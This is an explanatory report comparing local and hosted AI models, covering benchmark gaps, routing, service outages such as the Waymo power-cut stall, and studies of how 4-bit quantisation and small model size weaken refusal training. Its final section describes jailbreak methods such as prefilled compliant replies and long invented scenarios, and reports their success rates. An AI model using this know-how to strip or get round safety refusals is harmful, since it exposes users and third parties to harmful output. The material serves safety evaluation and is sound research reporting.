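Apple's evidence of quality comes from in-house graders, who preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. The remaining 31% or so had no winner. Apple compared the model only with its own older one, so the results show improvement but not how it compares with other companies' models. For Core Advanced, Apple's announcement gives results on speech, where graders preferred its dictation to the previous system's by 44.7% to 17.6%.

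### How far behind the leaders

Researchers often express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by looking up when a closed model first reached a new open-weight model's score. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, does this with one fixed index so that changes in the tests don't distort the trend, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary in Japanese. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

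| Models compared with the closed leaders | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026 | HeadTopics | 64 days at release |
| Most leading open-weight models, 2024–2026 | HeadTopics | 2–6 months |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks, 2026 | The Decoder | 4–7 months |
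| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Models that fit one gaming card, August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6–12 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most for a buyer, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to what a user would notice on new work. Epoch AI similarly warns that the real lag of small open models may be longer than it estimates.

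The shorter lags are for models that few people can run. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same line as K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware also reports a September 2026 comparison by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. On an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best open model that fitted on one server trailed the leader by 10 points. The best open model for a single graphics chip scored 40, which was 23 points behind the leader.

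A single release can change that comparison. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same company's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a high-end gaming card. Mozilla's figure of 40 seems to exclude this model. If both scores come from the same version of the index, the single-chip gap was about 11 points. A model that fits in memory may still run poorly, however. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model.

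Most people own less powerful machines. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* puts the practical limit for a PC with 16 gigabytes of memory at about 7 or 8 billion weights, and describes models of that size as a long way from those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Keeping easy requests local

A local model doesn't need to match the leading models if another model can take the requests it can't handle. In routing, a program called a router chooses a model for each request before any model answers, so that easy requests stay on the device and hard ones go to a server. Some routers compare the request with past examples, and others use a small language model to decide.

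Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, divided between four small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip. Compared with sending every request to the large model, a router that always chose the right model cut energy use by 80.4% and cost by 73.8%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64.3% and cost by 59.0%. The savings came mainly from using smaller models, since the Macs were less efficient than the data-centre chip.

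The simulation assumes that every wrongly routed request ends up with the large model, so quality never suffers. In practice, a router that mistakes a hard question for an easy one will deliver the small model's wrong answer unless another check catches it. The simulation also uses hosting services' per-token prices, even for the small models, and leaves out the price of the Macs, so its costs are optimistic for anyone buying hardware.

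Routing also determines which safety measures apply to a request, and the user may not know where the request went. Mitchell (2026) argues in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* that the company that controls the interface may control routing. A router that sorts requests only by difficulty can also defeat the purpose of a local model. It would send a complicated question about someone's medical history to a server, even though that might be the question the user most wanted to keep on the phone.

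### The reasons people give

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla reports that cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model. It also cites licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%) as priorities for buyers. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

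Only 51% of the developers who used open models had them in production, meaning in a live product, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers complained most often about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, and few complained about the quality of the models. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) adds that developers who had given up on open models cited maintenance and integration problems more often than those who kept using them.

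Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* states that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed AI. SlashData describes the 73% more narrowly, as the share of closed-model users at large enterprises who have reached production.

Companies seem to see the same trade-off between price and effort. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a survey from early 2025, found that 60% of respondents considered open-source AI cheaper to implement, while 48% said proprietary tools delivered value sooner. Free models save on licence fees, but it is less clear whether they are cheaper to maintain. In McKinsey's survey, 46% expected open tools to cost less to maintain, yet maintenance was one of the main complaints in SlashData's survey.

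National independence is a further reason for governments and large institutions to choose local models. Linux Foundation's *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI* asked what drives interest in AI under national control, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Control over data was chosen by 72%, security by 69% and economic competitiveness by 48%. The foundation supports open-source projects, so it too has an interest in the answer. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work. Such rules do not always require self-hosting, because a domestic provider could satisfy them.

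Some reasons for choosing a local model do require running it yourself. The AI Security Institute, as quoted in The Decoder, lists private hosting with no data flowing back to a provider, the freedom to customise a model, and a foundation that no provider can change or shut down. A customer of a hosted open model gets only some of these benefits, because the host handles the data and can drop the model, although the customer could then take the same weights elsewhere. Latency is cited mainly by companies that sell hardware. Mitchell says NVIDIA's case for desktop AI machines rests partly on latency, and warns readers to consider the sellers' commercial interests when judging such technical claims.

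Cost is often a better argument for hosted open models than for local ones. Engadget gives a price of $3,999 for the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI, and a measured speed of 38 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion weights. Running day and night for one user, it would produce about 3.3 million tokens a day. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a hosted price of 13.8 cents per million output tokens for a model of the same size. At that price, the machine would save about 45 cents a day and take 24 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

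If those tokens replaced the output of Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million, the machine would pay for itself in a month. But a model with 8 billion weights can rarely do the same work. Handling several requests at once would shorten both payback periods, so a busy company would benefit more than a single user.

### Where people actually run open models

Much of the evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models. Help Net Security reports that open-weight models processed about a third of its tokens by late 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts the share at 20%, and both it and Mozilla put open models' share of revenue at 4%. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight, according to Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos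 de los cerrados* (2026).

Ranking models by tokens can give a different order than ranking them by requests, because one long agent task may use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. In June, open models led OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests, Business Standard reports. In August, a DeepSeek model also moved into first place in requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

Mozilla's description of the open models' third as a share of real-world AI usage is too broad. As Help Net Security points out, OpenRouter's figures leave out services that people use directly, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They also leave out models that run on people's own machines. The open models on OpenRouter all run on servers, so their popularity there is consistent with the developers' interest in low prices, but it shows little about how many developers act on their privacy concerns by keeping data on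 their own machines.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that most users cannot run large open-weight models themselves and depend on a small number of hosting companies. The survey's 79% is compatible with that, because developers who use DeepSeek through a hosting company are using an open model, as are those who run it in the office. A survey could separate the two groups by also asking where the model runs.

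## When the connection or the provider fails: case reports

Developers who use a hosted model lose access to it whenever the hosting company has an outage, and sometimes when a company they have never dealt with has one. Running a model on their own device protects people from only some of these failures, because the device may still depend on a login, a remote database or a member of staff.

### Hours lost in a year

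Availability is the share of time for which a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and one with 99.5% for about 44. An app that needs several services at once does worse than any of them. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

*availability of the app = availability of service A × availability of service B × availability of service C*

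Suppose the email app needs a login service and a mail server that are each available 99.9% of the time, and a hosted model that is available 99.5% of the time. All three are available at once for 99.3% of the year, so the app is unavailable for about 61 hours.

Backups reduce downtime. Two models that fail independently and are each available 99.5% of the time would both be down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes. But if both run in a data centre that is itself down for 8.8 hours a year, a user who subscribes to both still loses those 8.8 hours.

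The large providers publish their own uptime figures. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) listed 98.82% for claude.ai over the previous 90 days, or about 25 hours of downtime. By 26 August, the figure had risen to 99.36%, or about 14 hours. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found 99.64% for ChatGPT in early September, or just under eight hours, and 99.94% for OpenAI's API.

OpenAI weights these hours, so they don't measure how long users had trouble. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI counts an outage affecting only some users at 30% of its length. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of full or partial outage between February 2023 and August 2024, but 2,744 after weighting.

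Chu and colleagues collected published reports of outages at eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a chatbot company. The typical incident took about an hour to resolve and over 90% ended within ten hours, but 6 to 8% lasted more than a day. ChatGPT had at least one outage on 11% of days. Incidents were most frequent between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, so for a company that uses a chatbot for office work, outages probably affect a larger share of working hours than of the year as a whole.

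The team saw no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that one could serve as a backup for another. But in their counts, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), about twice its usual rate. With so few days, this could be chance, or it could be because both services fail more on weekdays.

### How one fault spreads

A single case can show that a kind of failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens. The published cases are also not a representative sample. Chu and colleagues found post-mortems, which are written explanations of the cause, for only 6% of incidents, and the company at fault writes them.

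Some of the longest explanations of failures come from cloud companies, which rent out their data centres to other firms. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) covers one failure at Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) covers several at Azure. The table also includes OpenAI's reports on its own services.

| Date | What failed | Duration | Cause, according to the operator | Report |
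|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 15 hours | A routine system update cut servers off the network; ChatGPT's error rate reached about 35% | OpenAI |
| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia | 14.5 hours | Automatic software deleted a database's network address | AWS |
| 7–8 February 2026 | Azure in the western US | 20 hours | A transformer failed, and the generators started but their power did not reach the servers | Microsoft |
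| 9–10 March 2026 | GPT-5.2 on Azure, in seven regions | 20 hours | An update used settings that the software running the model did not support | Microsoft |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex | Nearly 7 hours | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong | OpenAI |
| 25 July 2026 | ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 51 minutes, then 34 | Automatic software reinstalled a faulty configuration that engineers had removed | OpenAI |
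| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI's models on Azure in Sweden | 6 hours | A planned update emptied temporary storage at a busy time | Microsoft |

The Amazon failure lasted far longer than the fault that started it:

1. A program that updates network addresses fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one.
2. A second program, clearing out old lists, deleted that one. The database DynamoDB now had no address, and nothing could connect to it.
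3. The system that starts new servers relies on DynamoDB, so it failed too.
4. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then the system that starts servers had such a backlog that it could not catch up, and problems spread to the equipment that distributes traffic. Full recovery took nearly 12 more hours.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a company with an open-weight model on a rented Amazon server could have kept using it. This would have worked as long as the company did not need to start another server or reach one of the broken services.

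In the GPT-5.2 case, Microsoft's usual precaution of installing updates in a few places first failed because those places had too few copies of the model for the fault to show. Its monitoring also classified one of the resulting error codes as a customer mistake, which delayed the response. The other GPT models on Azure kept working, so customers could keep their apps running if the apps were able to switch models.

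OpenAI did not name the supplier behind the 23 July outage, but it was very probably Microsoft. Petri's *Microsoft: West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error* describes an Azure failure that began in the same minute and had a matching cause. A bug removed network routes from more devices than engineers had intended. Once the routes were back, the supplier's automatic defences against flooding attacks began to drop traffic, and OpenAI's users had a second round of errors.

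Two days later, a faulty configuration broke an internal OpenAI service that handles logins, so people could not reach models that may have been working normally. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes a similar failure on 28 April, when users could not log in for 78 minutes.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours, while Google's Gemini had no official outage. Some news outlets blamed an outage in an Azure region in the eastern US, but Notebookcheck found no entry for one in Microsoft's records, and a day later neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given a cause. Customers don't know which data centres and networks two providers share, so they can't easily tell whether one would be a good backup for the other.

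A model can also be working but unable to help because it can't get the data it needs. For more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, the tools that let Claude search a customer's Microsoft 365 mail and calendar failed on many requests. Anthropic (2026) attributed this to a fault at Microsoft. A local model would have had the same problem with any message not already stored on the laptop.

### The cars that waited for an answer

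On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis still had power, and they make their driving decisions with computers in the car, for the timing reasons given earlier, but many of them stopped. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze in the middle of rides and disrupted traffic.

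Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars were waiting for confirmation. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that its plan is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the jams.

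Even a small shortage of staff can cause this. If, for example, staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12, after an hour 120 requests are waiting and the next car in line will wait 12 minutes. On an ordinary day with 8 requests a minute, the same staff would keep up easily, so nobody would notice the weakness.

Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stalled cars, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had too few people or its cars sent too many requests. But the case does show that a vehicle with an on-board model can still depend on its network, because the car could drive but still needed permission from someone elsewhere.

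During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and paused the service, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun to send the fleet more information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The confirmation check was a safety measure that Waymo introduced out of caution in the early days of its service. Using it less means relying more on the car's decisions. The cars presumably still need a connection to receive information about a power cut.

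Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut off the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

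### A model inside the robot

Robot makers have the same reasons to run the model on the robot itself. In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research company, announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which it presented as a way to deal with delays and poor connections. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* gives the same reasons for its successor, which can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples.

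A robot that runs its model locally loses some ability. Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* notes that a robot has far less computing power than Google's data centres, so the most demanding tasks might still need the full model in the cloud. According to The Decoder, the first on-device model succeeded at 63% of familiar tasks on a Franka, an industrial robot arm it had not originally been trained on. That is far from reliable, but it doesn't measure how much ability the robot loses by running locally, which would require testing the cloud model on the same tasks with the same arm.

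Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends placing the model between two other layers rather than relying on it alone to keep people safe. Above it, a reasoning model judges whether an action makes sense, for example whether an object is dangerous to hand to a child. Below it, controllers built for the particular robot prevent collisions and limit force.

The lower layer has to be in the robot because it must react at once. The upper layer could run on a server, but then the robot would lose part of its safety stack whenever the connection dropped. Its designers would have to decide whether it should stop, as the taxis did, or carry on without the check. Stopping is safe for an arm on a factory bench, but less so for a robot carrying something heavy down a staircase.

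### When the provider decides to change the service

In all these cases the operator wanted the service to work, but a provider can also decide to withdraw a model. An on-site copy protects customers against withdrawal more completely than against a power cut.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and people who had built habits or work around the older model lost access to it. After users protested, the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

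A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In August 2025 some Claude users complained of worse answers. Anthropic later traced the problem to three faults that affected only some requests, all in the systems that run its models, and denied lowering quality on purpose. An availability figure would not reflect most of this, because the servers kept replying.

Whole countries can lose access too. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, where it did not officially offer its services, that it would start blocking their use of its API on 9 July. Developers who had been getting around the restrictions had about two weeks to move to another model. Disputes between AI companies and armed forces over access depend on contracts, so a later section covers both.

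Providers have good safety reasons to keep these powers. If OpenAI had promised 60 days' notice before any change, it would have had to leave the harmful GPT-4o update of April 2025 in use for 60 days before withdrawing it. Blocking a country may keep a capable model from hostile hackers, but it also shuts out students who want help with their essays.

A fair arrangement would probably treat planned changes and emergencies differently. The provider can announce a retirement date and let developers stay on a fixed version until then, but it needs to act the same day on a dangerous fault. The customer still has to trust the provider to judge what counts as dangerous.

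### Machines at home fail too

Self-hosted systems also break, and they usually have fewer people maintaining them, which gives hosting companies a strong reply to anyone who cites these outages as a reason to self-host. Few self-hosted systems have a public status page, so comparing published outages makes the large providers look less reliable than they are.

Evidence from inside Microsoft supports part of this reply. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs models such as Llama. They traced 60% to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and processes requests. In most of those incidents, requests took too long or servers ran out of resources. Anyone who self-hosts needs an inference engine too, although a server with ten users is less likely to be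 overloaded than one with millions.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also from Microsoft, found instead that infrastructure was the main cause. The two studies may have defined infrastructure and engine differently, or covered different services.

A small organisation is likely to do worst at detecting incidents. Of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, Microsoft's automatic monitoring caught 74% before customers reported them and missed the rest. Even with engineers on call, a quarter of the incidents in April took at least 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took at least 49. Almost half of all the incidents only needed watching, but someone had to know enough to make that decision.

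For comparison, an office might have one server that breaks once a year. If it fails on a Friday evening and the only person who can repair it returns on Monday, the office loses 72 hours and its availability for the year is 99.2%. That is better than claude.ai's figure in June 2026 and worse than its figure in August. An office where nobody was working that weekend may hardly notice the outage, but a hospital would.

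Self-hosting does let the owner choose when to do updates and maintenance. Five of the seven outages in the table began with an update or planned maintenance that customers had not asked for. An office that hosts its own system can install updates on a quiet evening and keep the old version in case the new one fails. But it can also put off updates for years and leave known security holes open.

Using both arrangements is more reliable than using either alone. If a hosted model is available 99.4% of the time and the office server 99.2%, and they fail independently, both are down at once for less than half an hour a year. This estimate doesn't hold if one power cut can take down both the server and the internet connection. Microsoft's network equipment uses a similar fallback. On 30 September 2026, some of its gateways, which connect customers' offices to Azure, could not fetch their settings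 from a central service. Microsoft says that after about 30 minutes they loaded the last working settings from local storage and reconnected.

Switching to the backup also changes which safety measures apply, as routing does. Unless the office has set up its own filters, its staff will have the fewest protections during an outage, when they are also most likely to be in a hurry.

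## What making a model smaller or faster does to its safety: controlled experiments

Refusal training is often a local model's only safeguard, and the version people run is usually not the one its developer tested. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it still answers ordinary questions well, but assumes without testing that it still refuses the same requests.

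### How a copy can keep its scores and lose its refusals

At 4 bits, quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The better methods choose the rounding so that each layer of the model still produces nearly the same numbers as before. They minimise this quantity:

*error = sum of (original weights × inputs − rounded weights × rounded inputs)²*

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, object that nothing in this formula protects safety. (PTQ is post-training quantisation, which compresses a finished model.) The formula penalises an error that turns a refusal into an answer no more than an equally large error that swaps two synonyms.

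Small rounding errors can change whether a model refuses a request, because refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. For example, after a harmful request, a model might give "I can't" a probability of 52% and "Sure" 48%, with the software always picking the likelier start. If rounding shifts three percentage points to "Sure", the model complies. The same shift would not change the choice if the probabilities were 90% and 10%, so a test score averaged over thousands of ordinary word choices may barely change.

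Wee and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits several times, changing only the quantity the method minimised. They scored each copy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behaviour. The original model scored 50.3% before Meta's fine-tuning, which included safety training, and 62.6% afterwards. The compressed copy with the smallest numerical error scored 57.2%, so compression had undone almost half of the gain. The copy made with a method designed to protect safety had a larger numerical error but scored 60.1%.

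Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 51 combinations of model and format for losses of safety that quality measures miss. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers fell little or not at all, while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall in refusals was in Llama 3.2 1B after conversion to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method, even though the converted model's ordinary answers were better than the original's by one measure of quality.

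*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in medicine. Of five models, Qwen2.5 7B lost the least accuracy on exam questions at 4 bits, yet it became noticeably less likely to refuse harmful medical requests. However, the choice of model mattered more than compression. Refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models at 16 bits, before compression.

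### Attack success before and after compression

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that get the forbidden result. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the steepest increases. When the software picked each token in the same way for both models, the original Llama 2 7B complied with 25.1% of harmful requests and a 4-bit copy made with AWQ, another common method, complied with 42.4%, so compression added about 17 percentage points. The original complied with only 0.3% under different token-picking settings, but comparing that figure with 42.4% would overstate the effect of compression, because the change in settings weakens refusals by itself.

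Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, compared two sizes of Llama 2. After compression, the model with 7 billion weights worsened by 4.4 and 3.0 percentage points on two test sets, while the one with 13 billion improved by 0.7 and 2.0. The paper is inconsistent about the smaller model, because another passage lists the uncompressed model's figures as the compressed model's.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with five methods. Most changes in English were small and went in both directions. Kaya found larger changes, also in both directions, in models of about 3 billion weights.

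| Model | Compression | Test prompts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests, altered token choice | 25.1% | 42.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests, altered token choice | 10.4% | 17.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 4-bit weights, 8-bit intermediate results | Harmful requests | 28.1% | 32.5% | Li and colleagues |
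| Llama 2 13B | 4-bit weights, 8-bit intermediate results | Harmful requests | 9.0% | 8.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests | 9.7% | 11.0% | Al Hakim and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests | 9.7% | 9.0% | Al Hakim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests | 12.7% | 15.0% | Al Hakim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Simple rounding, 4 bits | Harmful requests, with a compliant reply already begun | 18.0% | 24.2% | Kaya |
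| Llama 3.2 3B | Simple rounding, 4 bits | Jailbreaks | 45.0% | 34.8% | Kaya |

For the Qwen2.5 3B test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. After compression, Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm.

Only the change within each row is meaningful. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Llama 2 7B on requests from the AdvBench collection, but their starting points were 0.3% and 28.1%. That gap probably comes from differences in set-up, and it is far larger than most of the effects of compression.

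### How many prompts a few points represent

The percentages Li and colleagues give for the first test set are consistent with a total of 520 prompts. If that total is right, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 146 prompts before compression and 169 afterwards, a rise of 23 prompts, or 4.4 percentage points.

To judge whether 23 exceeds chance, one can look at only the prompts whose result changed. If compression had no overall effect, each of these would be as likely to change for the worse as for the better, like a coin toss. A simple test is:

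*score = (prompts that got worse − prompts that got better) ÷ √(prompts that changed)*

Chance alone produces a score above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. If 53 prompts changed, 38 for the worse and 15 for the better, the score would be 23 ÷ 7.3, or 3.2, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 155 prompts changed with the same difference of 23, the score would be 1.8, which could be due to chance.

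Li and colleagues give only the totals, but Kaya's experiments suggest how many prompts might have changed. Compression to 8 bits, which hardly alters a model, changed the graded result for 3% to 10% of prompts, and compression to 4 bits changed roughly twice as many. At the 4-bit rate, about 31 to 104 of 520 prompts would change. The 4.4-point rise is therefore probably larger than chance alone would produce.

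The other three changes in *MOMAT* are too small to distinguish from chance. If the second set has 100 prompts, as its whole-number percentages suggest, the 3.0-point rise represents three prompts. Even if no other result changed, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The larger model's two improvements amount to four prompts and two prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand compression better, but their only evidence is a probable loss of safety in one small model.

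Kaya's results show the same contrast. After compression, Qwen3 4B complied with about 15 more of the 400 jailbreak prompts, a rise of 3.8 percentage points. This rise was barely significant as a single test, and not significant after Kaya corrected for running several tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, 54 prompts changed towards refusal and 13 towards compliance, a score of 5 in favour of refusal.

A model's refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while its responses to many prompts change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested compressing a model's cache rather than its weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the model answered a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused, and refused others it had previously answered.

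### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains little of the disagreement, since Kaya found opposite effects in two models with about 3 billion weights each. The compression method seems to matter more. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal rates fell by at least 10 points in 7 of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, while their quality held steady. In the six copies that used Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for the program llama.cpp, refusal rates changed by no more than 3 points, according to the grading model. Kaya also found no shift with Q4_K_M in the two models that had shifted with simple rounding.

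But no method is harmful or harmless for every model. AWQ lowered attack success by 15.9% across the small Qwen2.5 models that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*

Kaya's main experiment suggests why studies that use different models and formats can disagree without any of them being wrong. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors changed the models' scores by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed their effect, and halving them roughly halved it. The result therefore depends on how a particular pattern of rounding errors affects a particular model, although Kaya tested this on only two small models.

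Using fewer bits generally makes a loss of safety more likely. In the cache study, Gemma 2 9B refused about 73% of harmful prompts at both 16 and 4 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits.

Some methods also train the model briefly on sample text, called calibration data, while they compress it. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmless examples, the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama 2 7B rose from 0.3% to between 16.9% and 42.3%, depending on the method. With ten harmful examples, it rose to between 71% and 85%. Much of the increase seems to come from the training rather than the rounding. With harmless examples, a method called QLoRA produced a rate of 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding is much coarser. Someone who downloads a compressed copy may be unable to find out which examples its maker used.

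Tests in English can miss safety losses in other languages. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ, its share of safe answers fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic and from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share barely fell in English, but it fell 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. The team did not count nonsensical answers as safe, so some of these losses may come from nonsensical answers rather than from compliance with harmful requests.

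The measured effect on safety also depends on the test. The same copy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, while its attack success rate rose by little more than a percentage point. A model can apparently lose the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about safety and still refuse most harmful requests.

Grading models introduce errors of their own. Kaya's marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5 3B's replies as harmful, while the rate based on human labels was 38.3%. The 128-token limit cut off many replies just as they began to comply, and the grading model usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. The measured effect of compression was 6 points with the grading model and 19 points with the human labels.

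Graders can also record harm where there is none. One method left Gemma 7B able to produce only nonsense, yet two automatic graders recorded a 100% attack success rate. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed this and left that copy out of their analysis. Kadadekar had a second model regrade 11,470 answers. Its grades matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and all ten hidden losses remained.

### Safety training matters more than size

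Many on-device models are small from the start. Wang and colleagues tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion weights, in an evaluation first released in March 2025 and revised for a conference in November 2026. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 types of attack, from asking directly to building up to the request over a whole conversation. The average success rate across the attacks was above 40% for 36 of the models. When asked directly, 22 models gave harmful answers more than half the time.

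A model's size hardly predicted its average attack success rate. The correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to 21% of direct questions, while the final version of TinyLlama 1.1B, which is almost the same size, did so for 71%.

The clearest evidence that training affects safety comes from models of the same size and origin. MiniCPM 2B answered 19% of direct harmful questions after one stage of training and 46% after a further stage that taught it to prefer some answers to others. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training can reward helpfulness at the expense of refusals.

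Adding safety examples to the training made attacks less likely to succeed. A model with 1.5 billion weights that learned to reason from a larger DeepSeek model had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two models of the same size, whose training also included reasoning about safety, had rates of 7% and 2%.

Comparisons within a model family can make size look more important. The version of StableLM 2 with 1.6 billion weights answered 76% of direct harmful questions, while the version with 12 billion answered 19%, but the larger version may also have had better safety training. Makers of small models rarely disclose enough to separate the effect of size from that of training, and Wang and colleagues warn against firm causal conclusions from public models.

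A more capable model can be easier to trick with an elaborate prompt. One attack, which hides the request in a long invented scenario, succeeded 34% of the time against the SmolLM2 model with 360 million weights and 61% of the time against the one with 1.7 billion. The smaller model often loses track of the attacker's request, so the attack fails more often, but the same weakness would make the model bad at following complicated legitimate requests.

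### Shorter reasoning

Developers who want faster answers can also limit how much a model reasons before it replies. The DeepSeek comparison shows that the content of the reasoning matters. A 7-billion-weight model trained in the same way but without the safety examples answered 51% of direct harmful questions. Models in this family almost always began their reasoning by working out how to comply, with no sign of recognising the harm, so letting them reason for longer would not necessarily make them safer.

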